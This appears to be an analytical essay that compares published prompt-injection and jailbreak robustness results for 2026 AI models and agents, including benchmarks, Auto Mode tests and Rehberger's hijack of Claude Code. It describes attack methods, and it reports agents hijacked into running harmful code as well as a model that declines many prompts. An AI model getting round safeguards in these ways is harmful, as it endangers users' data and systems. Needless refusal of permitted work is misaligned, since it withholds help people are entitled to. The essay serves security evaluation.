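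*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) gives preliminary results for a defence that restricts an agent's actions from outside the model. The attack success rate fell from 4.2% with ordinary attacks to 2.6% with adaptive ones. An adaptive attacker could always fall back on the ordinary attacks, so the lower rate suggests either chance or an attacker that was weaker than it should have been. Treating 2.6% as an upper limit would be premature.

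Nasr and colleagues left out a related type of defence, in which the agent plans its actions before reading any outside text. Injected text can't change a plan that already exists, so their attacks would certainly have failed in most of the scenarios. They add that these defences suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. Their twelve results therefore don't show that a determined attacker can break every kind of defence.

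### What a break proves

One well-documented attack with a high success rate refutes a claim that attacks almost never succeed, provided the claim covers new attacks. If a developer says only that a filter blocks 98% of a published list of attacks, a new attack that gets through doesn't make that statement false.

Ranking the broken defences is much harder. The attack success rates of 71% for PIGuard and 96% for MetaSecAlign aren't directly comparable, because PIGuard was protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro, while MetaSecAlign is a separate model based on Llama. Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing their figures across defences, and some defences were tested with different definitions of success. An attack on StruQ succeeded if it made the model print a chosen phrase, while an attack on Data Sentinel had to make the model do a different classification task.

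The results on agents are easier to compare, because the scenarios and the query limit are the same. On Gemini, the attack success rate was significantly lower against PIGuard (71%) than against MELON (89%). However, Gemini also completed fewer ordinary tasks with PIGuard (39%) than with MELON (58%) or with neither (74%). A filter that blocked all outside text would stop every injection but make the agent almost useless, so a lower attack success rate doesn't necessarily mean a better defence. To rank the two, a tester would have to adjust both filters until they interfered equally with ordinary work, then attack them again.

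The human contest can't establish how the defences rank either, although it included undefended controls. For five of the six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with a filter called PromptGuard than without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share was 23.8% with the filter and 9.3% without. A filter is unlikely to make injections work better, so the difference more likely arose because different people submitted different numbers of attacks in the two conditions. These comparisons also tested each defence in only one scenario, and participants did not know which defence, if any, they were attacking.

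### Does a broken defence still raise the attacker's cost?

Defenders may reply that a defence can be useful without being unbreakable, a position central to the earlier dispute over limiting the attacker's computation. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, saying that detectors can block unsophisticated attacks. Their results support this, since PIGuard and MELON both cut the fixed template's success rate on Gemini from 30% to zero. The fixed template is a reasonable test of defences against attackers who only copy known prompts.

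The effort needed to break a defence is harder to assess when attackers adapt, because the usual figures leave out failed attacks. He et al. report that successful attacks took a median of 19 iterations against RETA and 11 against MetaSecAlign. On the Qwen model, these medians come from about 7 successes against RETA and 30 against MetaSecAlign, out of 240 attempts to break a case for each defence. An iteration also means something different in each of the six attacks, so the median depends on which attacks succeeded. The medians are therefore weak evidence of how much harder RETA is to break.

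Omitting failed searches can also hide a real increase in the number of queries an attack needs. On GPT-5 Mini, the median successful search took 73.5 queries with Spotlighting and 58 without it. But with Spotlighting the search succeeded in only 47% of scenarios, so when failures are counted, the median scenario was still unbroken after 800 queries. If this result holds up, Spotlighting increased the number of queries needed by far more than the difference between the published medians.

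Derya and Sunar make a similar argument for RTV, a detector they designed to replace JBShield. RTV examines several layers of the model instead of one for each signal. Their best attack on it succeeded on 7% of requests and took an average of 514.5 iterations per request, 13 times as many as their attack on JBShield. The reported JBShield average of 39.6 seems to leave out the 12 requests for which the attack found no candidate. At the limit of 600 iterations each, those requests alone would have made the average at least 72. If they are included, the attacks took about 230 iterations per success against JBShield and 7,350 against RTV, about 32 times as many.

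This is better evidence than a median over successes that attacking RTV takes more computation, because it includes the computation used in failed attacks. But it covers only one type of attack, designed by people who wanted RTV to work. RTV was also weaker than JBShield against PAIR, the existing rewriting attack mentioned earlier, detecting 58% of its prompts compared with JBShield's 77%. An attacker could use PAIR and avoid most of the extra computation.

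To show that a defence makes attacks take more effort, its developers would need to run the same attackers with and without it, on the same goals and with the same knowledge. They should plot success against money or queries, include every failed run, and report how many ordinary tasks the system still completes. They should also measure the effort of finding a way around the defence separately from the effort of reusing that method. Derya and Sunar had to design three successive attacks to beat JBShield, but anyone with the final version can now apply it to a new request in a few dozen iterations.

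## Why developers' tests rank current models differently

OpenAI reports that 0.05% of one set of prompt injections succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model of mid-2026. Anthropic reports that attackers succeed against the same model 20.0% of the time. Both figures can be right, because the two companies used different attacks and counted successes differently. Differences like these explain much of the disagreement between published tables, and why Anthropic's tests rank its own models in several different orders.

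### The Gray Swan benchmark

The 20.0% comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks that Anthropic published in July. It gives the probability that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds when the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
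| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The figure for Fable 5 is from the card's chart, as reproduced in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

The security firm Gray Swan worked on this test with several developers, including Anthropic, and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. It follows an earlier public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. For the new benchmark, contestants looked for attacks in 28 scenarios that give an agent a realistic job, such as coding or operating a computer. An attack succeeds if it causes irreversible harm, such as leaking private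 data or deleting files. The organisers removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that transferred well between models.

This makes the benchmark a static set of about 40 attacks per scenario. "Within 15 attempts" therefore describes an attacker who tries stored attacks, not one who learns from the model's replies. Choosing attacks that work on many models also favours shared weaknesses, so the benchmark may miss a weakness that only one model has.

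The models were also tested under different conditions. Contestants had attacked Gemini 3.1 Pro directly, so Anthropic warns that Gemini's result is not directly comparable with the others. Claude models ran without extra safeguards, while rival models ran on their public services, which may have them. That difference could only have helped the rivals, so it can't explain Claude's lead.

#### From one attempt to fifteen

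Single attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time. If every attempt had that chance and the attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed with probability 1 − 0.969¹⁵, or about 38%. The measured figure is 20.0%, so the successes must be concentrated in some scenarios.

Both figures would fit if Sol were vulnerable in 22% of scenarios, or about six of the 28, and each attempt in those had a 14% chance of success. They would also fit if the chance of success varied across scenarios according to a Beta distribution, like the one used earlier for forecasts, with every scenario at some risk. The success rate within 100 attempts would be 22% in the first case and about 37% in the second, so the published figures don't show how Sol would do against a more persistent attacker.

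An earlier Gray Swan benchmark continued to 100 attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the formula would give 38% for ten and 99% for 100, so it was fairly accurate at ten attempts but far too high at 100. The fall from 33.6% for Opus 4.5 to 2.0% for Opus 5 does not measure progress, because the attacks and scenarios also changed.

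#### How much do 28 scenarios show?

The card's text gives no confidence intervals for these rates and no results for individual scenarios. A rough calculation suggests that the smaller differences mean little. Opus 5's success rates were 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. One weak scenario in which each attempt worked 5.6% of the time would produce almost exactly those figures, even if attacks never worked in the other 27. Three weak scenarios could similarly produce Opus 4.8's 0.5% and 5.5%.

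The benchmark therefore can't show whether Opus 5 is more robust than Mythos 5 or Fable 5 in scenarios of this kind. The evidence that Sol is weaker than Opus 5 on this kind of attack is much stronger, but the card's statement that Sol is ten times as easy to attack is far too precise. If Sol is vulnerable in about six scenarios, the standard error of its 20.0% is about 7 points, which gives an interval of roughly 6% to 34%.

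### GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI obtained its 0.05% with GPT-Red, the automated attacker described earlier. The two results differ in at least four ways:

| | OpenAI's 0.05% | Anthropic's 20.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of injection | Direct | Indirect |
| What counts | Each attempt | Any success in 15 attempts |
| Source of the attacks | GPT-Red | People in a competition |
| Did Sol train on this attacker's work? | Yes | Not stated |

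OpenAI does not define "direct" in its announcement. NIST uses the word for injections that come from the user and not from outside material.

The 20.0% rate is 400 times the 0.05% rate, and the counting method explains only a small part of that difference. Sol's rate for a single attempt on the Gray Swan benchmark is 3.1%, so counting success within 15 attempts raised the rate about sixfold. Single attempts on the benchmark still succeeded about 60 times as often as GPT-Red's. The rest of the difference must come from the attacks, the scenarios and Sol's training against GPT-Red.

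The difference between direct and indirect attacks is probably not the main reason, because OpenAI's results vary widely within each kind. GPT-Red's direct injections succeed against Sol 0.05% of the time, but OpenAI says only that the rate is "below 10%" for one family of direct attacks that an early version of GPT-Red discovered. The Decoder reports that about 3.8% of a "stronger" set of injections succeed. For indirect attacks, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, reports a perfect score for Sol against known injections in connectors, which link a model to outside services.

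That perfect score is little help in ranking Sol, because the older models in the same table scored 99.8% or 100%. Anthropic recently stopped reporting an older Gray Swan benchmark for the same reason, after its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. The perfect score is also for a different version of the model. OpenAI updated Sol for ChatGPT in August but kept the July version in its coding product, Codex, and both have the same name.

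The tests also give different results for how much OpenAI's models have improved. OpenAI reports that, on its hardest direct-injection benchmark, Sol fails one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Sol (20.0%) did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.5 (20.8%). A test with 28 scenarios could easily miss a modest improvement, but it should have shown a sixfold one. The most likely explanation is that training against GPT-Red helped mainly with attacks that resemble GPT-Red's.

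OpenAI calls its jailbreak results "directional rather than definitive". It expects the results to vary more when the attacker has a large budget, because both the model and the automated grader must then withstand every attack.

### One model on several surfaces

A surface is the kind of software through which an agent meets outside text, such as a coding tool or a web browser. The Opus 5 card includes separate tests for three surfaces. For coding and computer use, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that made 200 attempts per scenario. The browser test used attacks by professional red-teamers, with ten attempts per scenario. These are the success rates without extra safeguards and with extended thinking, a setting that lets the model reason before it acts:

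| Model | Coding, per attempt | Computer use, per attempt | Browser, per attempt | Gray Swan, within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% | 5.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% | 5.5% |

The table does not support an overall ranking of the four models. Sonnet 5 has the lowest rate in coding and browsing but the highest on the Gray Swan benchmark. Mythos 5 does well everywhere except in the browser, where it is almost as weak as Opus 4.8. Opus 5 does beat Opus 4.8 in all four columns, which is good evidence that Anthropic improved the Opus line.

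Even the same setting can have opposite effects on different surfaces. When Anthropic turned off extended thinking, the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 rose from 7.0% to 17.4% in coding but fell from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser.

The coding test may also exaggerate the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Shade developed its attacks on "a previous set of models", which Anthropic doesn't name, and then used them on the newest ones. If Opus 4.8 was in that set, it faced attacks developed against it, while Opus 5 did not. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two models, because the gap is about as large in computer use, where Anthropic says the attacker optimised directly against the test cases.

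#### Attempts and scenarios

Attacks on Opus 5 succeed at almost the same rate per attempt in coding (0.56%) and computer use (0.54%), but the successes in computer use are much more concentrated. About 45 successes in 8,000 coding attempts were spread over 13 of the 40 scenarios, while all of the roughly 15 successes in 2,800 computer use attempts came from one of the 14 scenarios. The attack worked about 7.5% of the time in that scenario, so someone whose work resembles it faces a much higher risk than 0.54%.

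The number of scenarios broken is quite noisy. Anthropic repeated the coding test with probes, which are programs that scan the results of an agent's actions for hidden instructions, and the number of scenarios broken for Mythos 5 rose from 8 to 11. Probes should not help the attacker, so this rise is probably due to chance. Opus 5's 13 broken scenarios without probes are therefore only weak evidence that it is less robust than Mythos 5 in coding.

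Testing only one surface would give a misleading picture of Opus 4.6, an earlier model. According to SuperAlign's summary of the model's system card, no attacks succeeded in coding, even after 200 attempts. In computer use, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. The two 200-attempt rates match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number in Anthropic's later computer-use test. If the earlier test also had 14 scenarios, the exact 95% interval for the 78.6% rate runs from 49% to 95%.

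Models are better compared using results from the same card. Anthropic says that Shade's attacking agents improve over time, so the results in the Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 cards probably come from different attackers. The two cards are therefore not a safe basis for concluding that Anthropic's models became less robust in coding, where the figure rose from 0% for Opus 4.6 to 7.0% for Opus 4.8, or more robust in computer use.

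#### The effect of safeguards

In the browser test, Anthropic also tried Auto Mode, which combines probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. With Auto Mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5 in any of the 129 scenarios, and attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in one. Without it, attacks succeeded in 71 scenarios against Mythos 5 and 81 against Opus 4.8.

The headline that Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection therefore overstates the model's own robustness, although the article explains that the zero depends on Auto Mode. The figures with safeguards are right for users of the protected product, but a company that builds its own agent from the same model without those safeguards needs the unprotected figures, where the models differ by up to 30 points.

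### Zero of 720 and three of five

Two tests of Auto Mode in August 2026 seemed to contradict each other. In Auto Mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, takes many actions that it would otherwise ask the user to approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported an evaluation that the company had commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each and kept them hidden from Anthropic. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, Fable 5 or Sonnet 5 in Auto Mode.

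Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in Auto Mode. The Next Web reported in *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* that the user only asked for a summary of a web page, but the agent ran harmful code. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the main version of the attack worked in three of five runs, and that a second version worked in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another.

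Chance can't explain the difference. If Rehberger's attack had a true success rate of 0.5%, at least three successes would occur in only about one in 800,000 sets of five runs. The sample is very small, as Rehberger acknowledges, and the exact 95% interval for three successes in five runs is 15% to 95%, but even the lower end is far above zero.

The two tests measured different things. Trajectory Labs estimated an average over many scenarios, using attacks optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Rehberger designed an attack for this product and reported how reliably it worked once it was ready. The 60% to 80% figure is therefore the success rate of that one finished attack, not of attacks in general.

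The attack may not be a prompt injection, which is the category Trajectory Labs tested. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, first presented it as one, but a reader pointed out that the model never followed malicious instructions from the website, and Willison agreed. The attacker had instead set up the agent's environment so that a seemingly ordinary action did harm. A large test of prompt injections could show a success rate of zero even if this other kind of attack often worked.

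Rehberger's result shows that Auto Mode does not stop every attack, and Anthropic had not claimed that it does. Anthropic wrote that Auto Mode "does not eliminate risk" in an article that also describes attacks and mistakes that got through. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Auto Mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands, while the testers missed 86%. In a separate test with Apollo Research, a safety company, Auto Mode still missed 7% of synthetic attacks after Anthropic had strengthened it.

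#### How much of the zero comes from Auto Mode?

The 720 failed attempts provide little evidence about Auto Mode itself, because the models resisted these attacks almost as well without it. Anthropic gives an average success rate of 0.09% for its latest models with no permission checks or extra safeguards, which left Auto Mode almost nothing to prevent. If that average covers the same three models, it represents about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Zero successes in 720 attempts is also consistent with a success rate of up to about 4% in new scenarios of the same kind, as calculated earlier.

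Trajectory Labs also tested GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Attacks succeeded in 137 of 720 attempts (19.03%) when the agent had full access and in 42 of 720 (5.83%) with Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent of Auto Mode. Anthropic's article doesn't give the number of scenarios that produced the 42 successes, but it must be at least five, since each scenario ran only ten times. If it was exactly five, a simple paired test against Claude's zero gives a p-value of 0.06, just short of significance at the 5% level. The difference would be significant with six or more.

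Other conditions differed. Sol ran at its maximum reasoning effort and the Claude models at "high". The test did not cover the new version of Auto-review that OpenAI released shortly before Anthropic published the results. Every model faced attacks developed on another model, Opus 4.7, which is closely related to the Claude models but not to Sol. This could have hurt the Claude models if they shared Opus 4.7's weaknesses, or helped them if Anthropic had already fixed those weaknesses.

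Willison agrees with Rehberger that people should run such agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited network access and no passwords or keys. A sandbox limits the damage from a successful attack, so it is useful whichever test better predicts how often attacks will succeed.

### An independent test of Anthropic's models

Franco's study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ranks some of the same models using jailbreaks instead of prompt injections. The two kinds of attack that ran on all three models, tree search and a persuasion attack that rewords each request once, together succeeded 2.7% of the time against Fable 5, 5.8% against Opus 4.8 and 8.2% against Fable 5.1.

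The figures for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are very close to their Gray Swan results, 2.8% and 5.5%. This is a coincidence, since one test counts harmful answers to a user's requests and the other counts agents hijacked within 15 attempts. Fable 5 has the lower figure in both tests, which makes it somewhat more credible that it is harder to attack than Opus 4.8.

The newer generation shows why the two kinds of robustness need separate tests. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on the Gray Swan benchmark. Franco found Fable 5.1 to be the weakest of the three models tested, although it faced a newer attacker model than the others. Both findings may be correct, because a developer can make a model more resistant to hidden instructions without making it more resistant to a persuasive user.

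#### Changing the judges' rule

Five AI judges from different companies reviewed every apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four called the reply harmful. Other rules give different rates:

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
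| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 is the most robust model under every rule. Opus 4.8 looks slightly weaker than Fable 5.1 when one judge is enough, but considerably stronger when the judges must agree.

That reversal may come from an earlier step in the scoring. The panel saw only replies that another model had already flagged during the attack. In the tree search against Fable 5.1, the attacker model did the flagging, and the panel confirmed 94% of the replies it flagged. A different model flagged replies from Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and the panel confirmed 54% and 60% of them, respectively. So the flagging for Fable 5.1 was probably stricter and left out more borderline replies, which would lower Fable 5.1's rate most under the lenient rules.

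The choice of judges also changed the totals. An earlier version of *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* used the majority vote of three judges and counted 1,620 successes against Opus 4.8 and 702 against Fable 5. The current version counts 1,315 and 620. Opus 4.8 has the higher total in both versions, but comparing the old figure for one model with the new figure for the other would misstate the gap.

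#### Models that don't reply

The three models also differed in how often they replied. Opus 4.8 replied to 91% of the attack prompts, Fable 5.1 to 76% and Fable 5 to 56%. Among the prompts that got a reply, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 12.1% against Fable 5.1 and 9.7% against Fable 5. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under tree search comes largely from declining to reply.

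This doesn't make Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 equally robust to tree search. An attacker who gets no reply has failed, so the rate over all prompts is the better measure of risk. The models also replied to different prompts, and those that Fable 5 answered may not have been typical. Fable 5's low reply rate is still a reason for caution, because a model that declines so often might also decline many harmless requests. Testing the models on harmless requests would show whether it does.

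How often each model replied explains much less of the difference under the persuasion attack. Among prompts that got a reply, the attack succeeded 3.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.7% against Fable 5 and 9.5% against Fable 5.1.

The best choice of model also depends on the type of misuse. On cybersecurity requests, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against Opus 4.8 and about 1% or less against the two Fable models. On requests for psychological manipulation, Fable 5.1 had the highest attack success rate of any model in any subcategory, at 45.6%. Fable 5 had the best overall result but was the weakest of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%.

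### Questions to ask about a comparison table

OpenAI and Anthropic have already released newer models than most of those compared here. Developers also choose which results to publish. VentureBeat reports that in an independent test of GPT-5.2, jailbreak success rose from 4.3% to 78.5% in longer conversations, while OpenAI's system card had no equivalent figure. A developer that publishes its bad results can look worse than one that doesn't, so a missing figure should not count in a model's favour.

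These questions apply to any table that compares models' robustness:

- Which models did the attackers practise on, and did any of the compared models train against the same attacker?
- Is the threat a user who wants forbidden help, or an outsider who hides instructions in something the model reads?
- Does the percentage count attempts or scenarios, and how many attempts did the attacker get in each scenario?
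- How many separate scenarios did the test include, and could one or two of them account for the difference?
- Did each model run with the version, settings, surface and safeguards that the reader will use?
- Who decided what counted as a success, and does the order of the models survive a stricter or more lenient rule?
- How often did each model refuse or fail at ordinary work?
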